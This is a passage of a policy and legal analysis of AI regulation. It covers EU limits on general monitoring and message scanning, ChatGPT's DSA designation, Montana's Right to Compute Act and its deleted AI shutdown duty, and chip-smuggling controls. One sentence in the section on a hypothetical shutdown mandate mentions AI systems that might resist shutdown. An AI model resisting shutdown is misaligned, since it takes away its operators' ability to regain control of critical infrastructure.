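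| Case | What the company had to find | Whose material it had to check | Who identified the target? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scarlet* | Any file infringing the society's rights | Every customer's traffic | The provider's filter | Forbidden |
| *Glawischnig-Piesczek* | A defamatory post and near copies | Every user's posts | A court | Allowed |
| *Poland* | Works named by rightsholders | Every upload | Rightsholders, within legal limits | Allowed with safeguards |

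In all three cases, the company had to check everybody's material. The monitoring counted as "specific" mainly because it had a precise target that the company didn't have to choose or judge for itself. A legislature that copies the words "general obligation to monitor" may therefore fail to shield innocent users from automated checks. Private messages have further protection, because reading them interferes with the confidentiality of communications, a separate right in EU law.

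### Scanning private messages for child abuse material

A dispute over private messages has tested these limits since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse. Critics call it "Chat Control". Under the original proposal, a judicial or independent administrative authority could order a service to scan messages for abuse images for up to 24 months. It could also order scans for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, for up to 12 months. Mondaq's *Chat Control* notes that such orders could have applied to end-to-end encrypted services, whose messages only the sender and recipient can normally read.

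In October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council, which represents national governments, proposed dropping compulsory orders and permanently allowing voluntary scanning. Although the ban on general monitoring does not cover voluntary scanning, the EU's privacy rules for electronic communications prohibit it unless an exemption applies. The temporary exemption lapsed on April 3, 2026. A week earlier, Europol's executive director had expressed grave concern about how a lapse would affect investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

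The European Parliament revived the measure on July 9 by failing to reject the Council's text. Members voted 314 to 276 to reject it, but rejection required an absolute majority of 360, Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* reported. Parliament secured stronger protection for encrypted messages, and national governments then accepted it, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

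The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), lasts until April 3, 2028. It excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", which also rules out scanning them on a phone before encryption. Software that scans text may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to deduce the substance of what people wrote. A person must confirm suspected grooming or previously unknown material before the company reports it, and companies must publish their error rates. The law's recitals acknowledge that voluntary scanning still interferes with the privacy of all users.

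The permanent law remains unsettled. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, reports that negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament's negotiators insist that searches target particular users, have a judge's approval and cover only known material, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

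On November 27 the Irish presidency proposed making voluntary scanning permanent and also letting authorities order searches of individual users or parts of a service for known and new material, according to HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*. Critics replied that this adds one form of scanning to another. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that negotiators hoped to finish on December 8, but that important points were still open on December 2.

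Since 2022, the two sides have in a sense swapped positions on whether scanning should be compulsory. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the choice as whether services may voluntarily scan everyone or must scan suspects. Parliament considers compulsory scanning of suspects less intrusive than voluntary scanning of the whole population. A ban that covers only government requirements would still allow the voluntary mass scanning that most worries Parliament.

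#### The privacy case and the safety case

More than 600 scientists signed a letter in December 2026 supporting Parliament's position. They argue that software that matches known images is easy to evade and could lead to false accusations. TechRadar's *Over 600 scientists urge EU lawmakers to halt private message scanning* reported that they don't believe anyone can currently build a reliable system for detecting new images and grooming with an error rate below a few percent. An error rate of 2 percent across 10 million innocent messages would produce 200,000 false alarms. Each could expose a family photograph or an intimate conversation to a stranger, even if the stranger then dismissed the alarm.

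The first argument for scanning is that children's privacy is violated again each time somebody shares images of their abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, considers the matching technology effective and calls several of the scientists' objections misconceptions. It also told TechRadar that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse. Parliament's approach also has a practical problem, because scanning is sometimes how the police learn that a suspect exists, and a judge can't approve the search of a person whom nobody yet suspects.

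The safety argument for required monitoring is stronger for known images, because the software has something definite to match. Detecting grooming depends on context, so errors are likely to be greater and the argument against monitoring is stronger. This difference matters for chatbots because most worrying conversations with them are more like grooming than like a copy of a known photograph.

### How the Digital Services Act applies to chatbots

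On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive that status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. By January 2027, the company must assess and reduce systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to minors. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue.

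Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reported that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that much ordinary chat involves no search, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. They argue that OpenAI might still have to assess chat as a "related system".

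The DSA defines a search engine as a kind of intermediary service, so Article 8 should protect ChatGPT's search function from general monitoring duties. It is less clear whether Article 8 also protects the chat function. Saved prompts look like information that OpenAI hosts for its users, but the answers come from OpenAI's own model. If chat counts as a related system but not as an intermediary service, OpenAI would have to reduce chat's risks without clear protection against pressure to do so by monitoring conversations. The EU could remove the doubt by expressly extending Article 8 to conversations with AI systems.

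### Applying the two models to AI

#### Chatbot conversations

A duty to search all conversations for signs of crime would be general monitoring under the European model, at least if that model covers chat. The company would have to decide which conversations were suspicious, as Scarlet would have had to do with its filter. A court could still order the company to review one account. A law modeled on CALEA would require the company to be able to produce that account's conversations but let it choose how to design its system.

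Neither drafting model was designed for a service that processes everything its users write. A telephone company can carry a call without understanding it, but an AI system can't refuse a request for help with a biological weapon without examining it. A ban that treated this examination as monitoring would prevent the legislature from requiring refusals. The better distinction is between software that only affects the answer and software that creates a record or alerts a person.

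#### Logs

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 12, the logs must serve purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. Companies that provide or use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Like CALEA, the act requires a capability and leaves most of the design open. It doesn't require anyone to read everybody's conversations, and it separately preserves the DSA's rules on intermediaries, including Article 8.

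A ban on required monitoring needs to address keeping logs as well as reading them. A log may contain only a time and an error code, or it may contain everything a user wrote. When a provider must keep users' conversations, users lose the protection of deletion even if nobody reads the logs. In May 2025, for example, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until late September.

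#### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. An identity check does not reveal what a customer computes. Article 15 expressly allowed duties to identify customers on request, but a duty to verify every customer in advance goes further.

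Identity checks take away people's anonymity and create a store of documents that thieves could steal. They can also make other measures narrower, since a company that knows which users are foreign need not suspend a model for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A ban on "monitoring" doesn't clearly cover identity checks, so a legislature should decide on them separately.

#### Workload monitoring

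A duty to inspect what every customer computes would be much closer to the filter in *Scarlet* than a duty to report each customer's total chip-hours, which would disclose little. A middle course based on CALEA would require the company to be able to isolate one customer's workload under a court order and to have its own staff carry out the search, but would bar officials from prescribing a particular meter in the chip.

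The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to suspend risky "use patterns" would require a company to monitor content for some patterns but not others. A company can detect a sudden flood of requests from one account without reading them, but it would have to examine what everyone writes to detect a pattern defined by subject matter.

### No-monitoring clauses in American bills

American drafters have a model for requiring companies to report material without requiring them to search for it. Section 2258A of title 18 requires online providers to report child abuse material that they know about. Under its privacy clause, the section does not require a provider to "monitor any user, subscriber, or customer", or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material.

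A ban on required monitoring can protect privacy and also help prosecutors use evidence that providers find voluntarily. The US Constitution restricts searches by the government and its agents, and courts have generally treated a provider's voluntary scanning as a private search. If the law required the scanning, defendants would have a much stronger argument that the provider was acting for the police without a warrant.

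Bills on children and technology differ over age checks. The Kids Online Safety Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, covers online platforms in general. Under its rule of construction, the bill would not require platforms to collect age data they do not already collect, or to implement an "age gating or age verification functionality". The GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots introduced that October, would require companies to verify users' ages.

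Several duties in SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so the operator need not check everyone's age. But the law also requires a protocol for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service, and software has to examine conversations to recognize such statements. A badly drafted ban on monitoring might prevent a legislature from requiring these referrals, which can save lives without any report to the authorities.

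Like the chip clause, a rule of construction on age verification doesn't address indirect pressure. A company that faces heavy liability for every child it fails to protect may check everyone's age even though the statute doesn't require it to. The European phrase "de facto" addresses this better, if it appears in the operative text and not only in a recital.

### A clause permitting review after an incident

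The following clause combines the European prohibition with CALEA's controls on individual searches:

> (1) No authority, including a court, may require a provider of an AI model or computing service to carry out general monitoring, or impose a duty that the provider cannot reasonably meet without it. (2) "General monitoring" means examining or retaining the content of users' conversations, or the substance of customers' computations, without specific grounds to connect those users or customers with a serious incident. It does not include automated processing that only determines how a model responds and creates no report or lasting record about the user. (3) After a serious incident, or on credible evidence that one is imminent, a court may order a provider to preserve and review records. The order must identify the incident and cover only the accounts, period and data likely to be connected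 with it. The provider's own staff must carry out the review. If delay would endanger life, an official may issue the order but must seek a court's approval within 48 hours. (4) This section does not limit a duty to report a serious threat that the provider already knows about, to keep and search technical event logs that contain no content, or to verify customers' identities.

A full bill would also define a serious incident, for example as one that causes or threatens death, serious injury or major damage to essential services. The clause restricts only what authorities may require, so a company could still choose to scan every conversation. A legislature that shares the European Parliament's concern would need a separate privacy rule for companies. Because the clause covers courts, it would have prevented the order to preserve ChatGPT logs for a copyright case, which would have disadvantaged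 plaintiffs who needed the evidence.

#### A threat in a chatbot conversation

Suppose a man spends three weeks asking a chatbot about the guards and entrances at a railway station. Under the clause, no authority could make the company search all conversations for signs of an attack plan, so he might go unnoticed. If the company's own software flagged him and an employee concluded that he was dangerous, a reporting duty could apply. If his sister called the police, an official could order a review of his account the same afternoon. The order could extend to another account that used his payment card, but not to everyone who had asked about the station.

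A reporting duty that applies only to what a company knows, as in this example, gives the company a reason to know less, because it would have nothing to report if it stopped checking conversations. Legislators could reduce this incentive by protecting companies from liability when careful voluntary checks miss something, but they could not remove it entirely without requiring the checks.

#### An attack from a cloud account

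Suppose an AI agent running on rented servers disables a hospital's computers. The hospital can trace the attack to one cloud company and a two-hour period, when 4,000 customers were active. An order to inspect all 4,000 workloads would fail, because almost none of those customers were involved. The company could instead search its connection logs for traffic to the hospital. If that left three accounts, a court could order a review of what they were running.

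This works only if the logs still exist. Paragraph (4) would let a legislature require cloud companies to keep them, perhaps for the six months that the EU AI Act uses for high-risk systems. Connection logs might show that somebody had contacted a clinic or a newspaper, so the same law should restrict who can search them and for what purpose.

The clause works better for the hospital attack than it would for someone who used a chatbot to develop a pathogen, because the first visible incident in that case might be an outbreak. A legislature could respond by requiring companies to screen every conversation for a short list of catastrophic requests and report what they find, but it should write that duty as an explicit exception to the ban. Calling it "specific monitoring" would stretch the European distinction too far. A dangerous biology question has no fixed form to match, so the company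 would have to make the kind of independent judgment that the court in *Poland* refused to require of platforms.

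## Using a general test instead of a named ban: right-to-compute laws

Bans on kill switches and on general monitoring must define what they prohibit, so officials can look for a device that falls just outside the definition. A legislature can avoid defining any device by making every government restriction on computing pass the same strict test. Supporters call this protection a right to compute. Montana became the first state to adopt one in April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

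The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reported that the bill's sponsor, state senator Daniel Zolnikov, sits on the institute's board and complained of "a lot of very bad AI legislation" elsewhere. The Senate passed the bill 50–0 and the House 61–38.

### How Montana's test works

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) starts from a finding that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a right to own and use computational resources. Any government action that restricts owning or using these resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict fundamental constitutional rights, and those laws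 often fail it.

The definitions are very broad. "Computational resources" are any tools, digital or analog, that help people compute or handle information, so the term covers a data center and also a slide rule. "Government actions" include laws, ordinances, permits, conditions and tests, whether they come from the state, a county or a city. To defend a restriction, the government has to establish four things:

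1. It is pursuing an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public".
2. It cannot achieve that interest "through less restrictive means".
3. The restriction is demonstrably necessary, which suggests that officials need evidence and not just a plausible worry.
4. The restriction is narrowly tailored, so it doesn't cover much more activity than the interest requires.

The act lists four interests that qualify, without excluding others:

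- ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- addressing deception and fraud
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending nuisances caused by data-center buildings and equipment

The less-restrictive-means condition is part of the definition of a compelling interest, and the definition "includes" four listed interests. A government lawyer could therefore argue that a listed interest automatically meets the condition, so the government has to prove only necessity and tailoring. For an unlisted interest, the government would have to prove the condition as well.

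The main sentence is also ambiguous. It covers restrictions on computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights". That clause could mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that the test applies only to restrictions that do. The act's statement of intent applies the test to "any restrictions", which favors the broader reading.

The act places one duty on private companies. A company that uses a "critical" AI system to control critical infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must take account of a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the duty. The act names no agency to check the policy and sets no penalty for not having one.

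An AI system is critical only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same term for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, software that runs a power station might not count as critical.

### From a shutdown capability to a risk policy

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), the version that Zolnikov introduced in January, demanded much more of companies.

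| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on AI-controlled infrastructure | Be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | Develop a reasonable risk management policy after deployment |
| Review | Review and test a policy every year, including a plan for operating without the AI | No review or test |
| AI systems covered | All | Only "critical" systems, with many exclusions |
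| Listed interest concerning infrastructure | Ensuring that people can shut the AI down and take back control | Ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy |
| Interests that can justify a restriction | Those in "public health or safety" | Those in "protecting the public" |

Zolnikov himself requested the committee amendment, which the Montana Legislature's marked-up text shows replacing the shutdown duty and removing shutdown from the list of interests. The committee approved the amended bill 13–0 in February. A company can now comply by writing a document, even if nobody at the facility can turn the AI off. The wider wording on interests does help regulators a little, because fraud is hard to classify as a matter of public health or safety.

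Public summaries of the law are out of date. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), a page on a widely used bill tracker, still describes the law as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". That was inaccurate even for the original bill, which required the ability to shut down an AI system but didn't require anyone to do so.

The same mistake appears in *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), a post in which the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, urges Michigan to follow Montana. The post describes the Montana law as having a shutdown mechanism, an annual risk review and a test limited to public health or safety. All three come from the bill as introduced. A Michigan legislator who relied on the post could copy the enacted text and wrongly believe it included a shutdown requirement.

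### A shutdown mandate under the test

Suppose a Montana agency issues a rule much like the deleted duty, and a power company sues. The rule requires any company that uses AI to run a power station to be able to switch the AI off and return the station to human control within ten minutes, and to practice doing so once a year.

The company has to show that the rule restricts its use of computing. The agency could reply that the company can still use any AI it likes. But the act covers conditions and tests, and the company can't run its AI until it has manual controls and trained staff, so a court would probably apply the act's test.

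The agency should be able to establish a compelling interest, since a power station that nobody can control endangers the public. The company would point out that legislators considered listing shutdown as an interest but removed it. That is a fair argument, but the list is open-ended, and legislators may have thought a statewide duty too expensive even though they considered the interest important.

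The agency would have more trouble with the question of less restrictive means, because the legislature itself chose a milder measure, the risk management policy. The agency would need evidence that a policy isn't enough. A drill in which several stations had good policies but took hours to regain control would be strong evidence. A general warning that AI systems might resist shutdown would be much weaker evidence, at least to a court that read "demonstrably" strictly. Requiring such evidence is a serious drawback when disasters are rare, because the best evidence that a precaution was necessary may come only after an accident it would have prevented.

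The agency would also have to defend the rule's details. Ten minutes is hard to justify for a station that can run safely for an hour without supervision, and the rule shouldn't cover software that only advises human operators. If the agency prescribed a particular switch, the company could point to another device that works as well and costs less. The test therefore favors performance standards over design standards, even though it doesn't name any device.

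| Hypothetical agency rule | Main difficulty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A power station must be able to return to human control before it becomes unsafe | Showing that a written policy is not enough | Could pass with good evidence |
| Every business must be able to switch off any AI it uses | Tailoring, since the rule would cover a bakery's ordering software | Would probably fail |
| Every AI chip in Montana must contain a kill switch that the state controls | Less restrictive means, since operators could hold the controls themselves | Would almost certainly fail |

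If the legislature imposed the mandate itself, the test would matter much less. The act covers "any law", but one legislature can't bind the next by ordinary statute, and courts would normally apply the newer and more specific law. The legislature also decides which purposes are lawful. A challenger would have to persuade a court that the Montana constitution protects computing, and the court would not be bound by the legislature's finding on that question. The act does not limit federal law, so it would not block the federal AI Kill Switch Act.

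### The first lawsuit

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted the act, but a case has begun. In October the Missoula City Council broadened its definition of a data center to keep data centers from expanding within the city. CubCloud AI, a local company with 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data center, sued in November, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). The company wants to house more computers in a separate new building, which it says would cause no nuisance noise or odors.

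CubCloud's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, accepts strict rules for much larger data centers. He objects that the city treats his company like one of them, which he compares to putting a Missoula grocery store in the same category as Walmart. Legally, this is an argument about tailoring. The city attorney replies that the act does not let data-center companies "locate wherever they please" (MTPR, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026).

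The case concerns zoning, but the court may have to decide whether the test covers every restriction and how much evidence "demonstrably necessary" requires. Its answer to either question would affect a future shutdown rule. The plaintiffs, whose lawyers are from the Goldwater Institute in Arizona, say they hope to set a precedent for other states.

Even before anyone sued, officials hesitated to act because they were unsure what the act allowed. After a company proposed a 5,000-acre data center in Yellowstone County, residents demanded that the county block it. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the commission's chair, Mark Morse, as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do." KTVQ's *Yellowstone County commissioners make move to gain more control over data centers* reports that the commissioners drafted a letter asking state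 legislators to clarify the act and preserve local zoning powers.

Missoula County's lawyers gave somewhat clearer advice. According to Kidston's *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations*, they concluded that the act probably rules out a permanent ban on data centers. The county may still be able to regulate the centers' noise, backup power, water use and location. Montana legislators had by then requested about 50 draft bills on data centers for the session that begins in January 2027, so they may revise the act before a court interprets it.

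### Similar bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted its own version in August 2025. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* has Montana's test and the same four interests. It leaves out the duty on infrastructure, so it doesn't require any facility to have a risk policy, even though one of the four interests is in making AI-controlled facilities develop them.

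New Hampshire's bill, the General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026), took the same approach and added the state's constitutional right to privacy as a basis for the right. Its main sentence was a direct prohibition, "No government entity shall restrict", which avoids the ambiguity in Montana's sentence. The House passed the bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). A proposed amendment to the state constitution also failed, according to LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026). Unlike an ordinary statute, the amendment could have bound future legislatures.

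Ohio's bill differs more from Montana's act. The committee version of the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* binds state agencies and local governments but expressly excludes the legislature. Under its test, a restriction fails if the government could achieve its interest "without burdening" lawful computing at all, while under Montana's, a restriction fails if a lighter one would do. The interests the bill lists include the "continued and reliable operation of critical infrastructure facilities", which describes the purpose of a shutdown rule quite well. An Ohio agency could therefore defend the power-station rule more easily than a Montana agency could, although it would still have to tailor the rule narrowly.

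Ohio's bill would also require a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure, and the policy would have to conform to a recognized framework, not just consider one. The drafters evidently worked from Montana's text or a closely related one, because both refer to a "4200" standard from the International Organization for Standardization, apparently meaning ISO/IEC 42001. A House committee approved the amended bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but there is no sign that the full House has passed it.

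South Carolina legislators introduced a right-to-compute bill in January 2026, and South Dakota considered one. A similar measure in Idaho failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Montana appears to be the only state that has enacted such a law.

### Choosing between a general test and a named ban

Montana also has a law that names what it forbids. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), local governments may not keep cryptocurrency-mining businesses out of industrial zones or impose requirements on them that don't also apply to data centers. A county official can check a draft ordinance against these prohibitions more easily than they can judge whether it is "narrowly tailored".

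| | Ban on a named mechanism | General test |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | High if the definition is good | Low until courts have decided several cases |
| Breadth | Misses devices outside the definition | Covers every device, along with rules that nobody meant to block |
| Litigation | Mostly about whether a device fits the definition | About the evidence for each new restriction |
| Obsolescence | The ban stays until the legislature changes it | The result can change with the evidence |

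The uncertainty of a general test matters most when a legislature wants to reassure buyers. A customer in Singapore could rely on a law that bars any US official from requiring a remote disabling mechanism. Under a general test, the customer would know only that the government must justify the requirement, perhaps after years in court.

A general test adapts better as technology changes. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute argues in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) that a rule against harmful conduct lasts longer than technical mandates that write today's assumptions into law. ALEC's Morabito likewise told New Hampshire legislators that the test was technology-neutral and would "future-proof" their laws. The same argument applies against named bans. If engineers found a safe way to split the key to a kill switch, an agency could take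 that into account under a general test but not under a named ban. Someone who objects to kill switches on principle would see this flexibility as a defect.

Barkley argues more broadly that governments should have to justify restrictions, and should punish misconduct instead of limiting the tools people use. Punishing misconduct works well for fraud, because a court can also compensate the victim afterward, but it works badly for shutdown, because nobody can install an off switch after losing control of the system. Barkley replies that a government with a compelling reason can still regulate, but this is little help to an agency that can't yet prove its precaution is necessary.

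Gizmodo reports that critics warn that right-to-compute laws may mainly benefit large corporations by limiting state and local regulation. The first company to sue is tiny, but much larger ones could use any precedent it wins. Under a general test, a small county may also drop a lawful rule because it can't afford to defend it, whereas a named ban would not affect that rule.

A legislature that prefers the general test can still keep shutdown requirements available by restoring the interest that Montana deleted:

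> ensuring that the operator of a critical infrastructure facility can disable an artificial intelligence system that controls the facility and return the facility to human control

An agency would still have to show that its rule was necessary and narrowly tailored, but a company could no longer argue that the legislature had rejected the interest behind the rule. The word "operator" leaves control with the people running the facility. To also rule out a kill switch held by the state, legislators would need to add a named ban, because the general test only makes such a switch hard to justify.

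## Checking what a ban leaves of the safety objective

Montana's legislators deleted a shutdown duty from their bill and put a written policy in its place. A legislature that removes a means of compliance in this way should check what the remaining means can still do. The check takes four steps:

1. Split the safety objective into functions. Most safety laws need some mix of five: deterring people from causing the harm, detecting it, stopping it while it continues, recovering what was lost, and punishing those responsible.
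2. List the means available for each function, including means under other laws.
3. Strike out whatever the ban covers, everywhere it appears, because one device can serve several functions.
4. Find the functions with nothing left, and ask whether they were already empty before the ban.

A means should stay on the list only if somebody has the power, the money and a reason to use it. Laws requiring people to wear seat belts were a good substitute for the seat-belt interlock in 1974, but Congress stopped encouraging states to pass them.

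### Chip smuggling, function by function

The table applies the check to the Chip Security Act, assuming Congress adds a full ban on requiring remote disabling. The clause in the June text is weaker than a full ban, but none of the mechanisms the act lists can switch off a chip.

| Function | What the ban removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deter | The buyer's fear that a smuggled chip will stop working | Fear of discovery, prosecution and losing future supply |
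| Detect | The license requests that an expiring license would generate | Audits, attestations, signal-based location checks and official records |
| Stop | Kill switches, geofencing and expiring licenses | Seizure on the way, but nothing in the act once the chip is running |
| Recover | Nothing | Seizure in countries that cooperate, and almost nothing in China |
| Punish | Nothing | Fines, prison and refusal of further licenses |

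The ban causes most of the gap under "stopping". Customs officers can seize a shipment if they know about it, but a signal check reveals little while a chip is unpowered in a crate. The ban doesn't cause the weakness under "recovery", because a kill switch can't return a chip.

#### Weak points in detection

The act helps detection most, though its text leaves several gaps. Avellar and Grunewald propose a video or on-site inspection when a signal check finds an anomaly. A video inspection takes fewer resources than a visit, but the company could stage it or generate the footage with AI.

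Rehman objects that the act calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which gives a company time to prepare. She compares these audits with nuclear inspections, where a cheat has to hide something. A chip smuggler has the harder job of making missing chips reappear, perhaps by borrowing some and changing their labels. Auditors who check the chips' identities electronically would be difficult to fool in this way.

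A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Huizenga's original bill required license holders to report promptly any credible information that a chip was not where it should be. The committee version of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell the Commerce Department's export bureau when a check fails. In the June text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the rule "may include" such a duty. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still described notification as compulsory in December. If the final text keeps "may" and the department does not impose the duty, a chipmaker that learned 1,000 chips had vanished would not have to report it under the act.

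The Secretary is also allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The act doesn't direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States, so chips bought there and smuggled abroad might never have had a location check.

#### Foster's proposal for an operating license

According to a November 2026 Infobae report, the act's main limit is that it would let officials locate processors but not deactivate those that smugglers had diverted. Representative Bill Foster plans an operating-license bill for next year that is meant to close this gap.

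In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules on both tracking chips and preventing them from starting up without a proper export license. The Chip Security Act covered only tracking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, the start-up lock would be much harder to build than the tracker. Foster said he would discuss the details with chip and module makers.

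A license check at start-up works well against smuggling, because a smuggler normally has to move a chip while it is switched off. The check would both detect and stop smuggled chips, since a chip that couldn't get a license wouldn't run, even if nobody had noticed that it was missing. But the licensing authority would still need a way to recognize a chip in the wrong hands. A shell company that obtained a valid license under false pretenses would pass the check, unless the license also depended on the chip's location.

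The June clause would not block Foster's proposal, since it governs only the interpretation of the Chip Security Act. A full ban on requiring remote disabling would block it unless Congress wrote an exception or repealed the ban.

### Methods that dropped off the study list

The limit extends to research. Huizenga's original bill told the Secretary to assess possible further mechanisms and listed four kinds of method to examine:

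- ways to prevent people from tampering with chips
- "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip was computing
- methods to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips
- any other method the Secretary considered appropriate for preventing unauthorized use

The marked-up draft that the House Rules Committee published in July 2025 struck out workload verification and the modification of illicitly acquired chips, and the June 2026 text includes neither. The drafters also narrowed the purpose of the assessment. The Secretary was originally to look for ways to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use, but the corresponding item now covers only detecting illegal diversion.

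The item on other methods remains, so the Secretary may still study a kill switch or a workload check. But an official with a small budget and an annual deadline will probably study what the statute names. If nobody studies the other methods, Congress could debate Foster's bill without an official estimate of what a start-up lock would cost, how much it would slow a chip or how easily a smuggler could defeat it.

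Supporters of the deletion can argue that a mandatory study creates momentum toward a mandate, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law feared. This concern is a reason to separate the study from the power to require what it recommends. Congress could restore both methods to the list and state that the Secretary needs a new law before requiring either. Buyers who distrust any official interest in disabling chips might still object, but they would at least have a firm promise that the study alone could not lead to a mandate.

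Losing workload verification matters for a different kind of evasion. The Standard reported that some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centers instead of buying them. A location check on a rented chip in Malaysia would correctly show that the chip is where it is allowed to be. Disabling it would be a crude response because other customers may share the same machines. The remaining tools are customer identity checks and the Commerce Department's November 2026 rules on remote access, and neither reveals what a customer with a false identity is computing.

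### The scale of smuggling and of enforcement

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that through the end of 2025, smugglers took chips to China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. That figure is the median estimate, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and the press, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. It also estimated sales on China's gray market from the number of vendors and the size of their orders. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. They are a useful check on each other, but both use some of the same press investigations, and the market estimate draws on the earlier study that produced the figure of 140,000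 chips for 2024.

Customs records also support this. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but a sixfold gap is rare.

In October 2026, Nvidia called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already had, Infobae reported. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled computing power is about 3 percent of the world's AI total but roughly a third of China's. Smuggling on that scale could have little effect on Nvidia's finances and still defeat much of the purpose of the export controls.

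The least well-supported estimate is the share of diversion that anyone discovers. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25 percent and a range from 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. Many of those discoveries come long after the chips have left.

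The Commerce Department's export bureau, which would act on the alarms, is small for the job. Transformer reported in September 2025 that its resources were extremely constrained, and Tom's Hardware cited a Senate finding that it relied on chipmakers to comply voluntarily. The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to add ten employees. If, to use invented figures, 1 million exported chips were checked monthly and 1 percent failed, each new employee would have 1,000 failures a month to explain. One broken network link could account for hundreds of failures at once, but a detection law still needs a budget for investigating failures as well as a mechanism for detecting them.

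### What disabling adds to detection

Suppose a diverted chip has a working life of four years, or 1,460 days, and officials discover the diversion on day 60. Figures in this example are illustrative unless a source is named.

use prevented by disabling = (1,460 − 60) ÷ 1,460 = 96%

Detection alone does not stop this chip from running for the other 1,400 days. It helps only through later penalties and refused sales.

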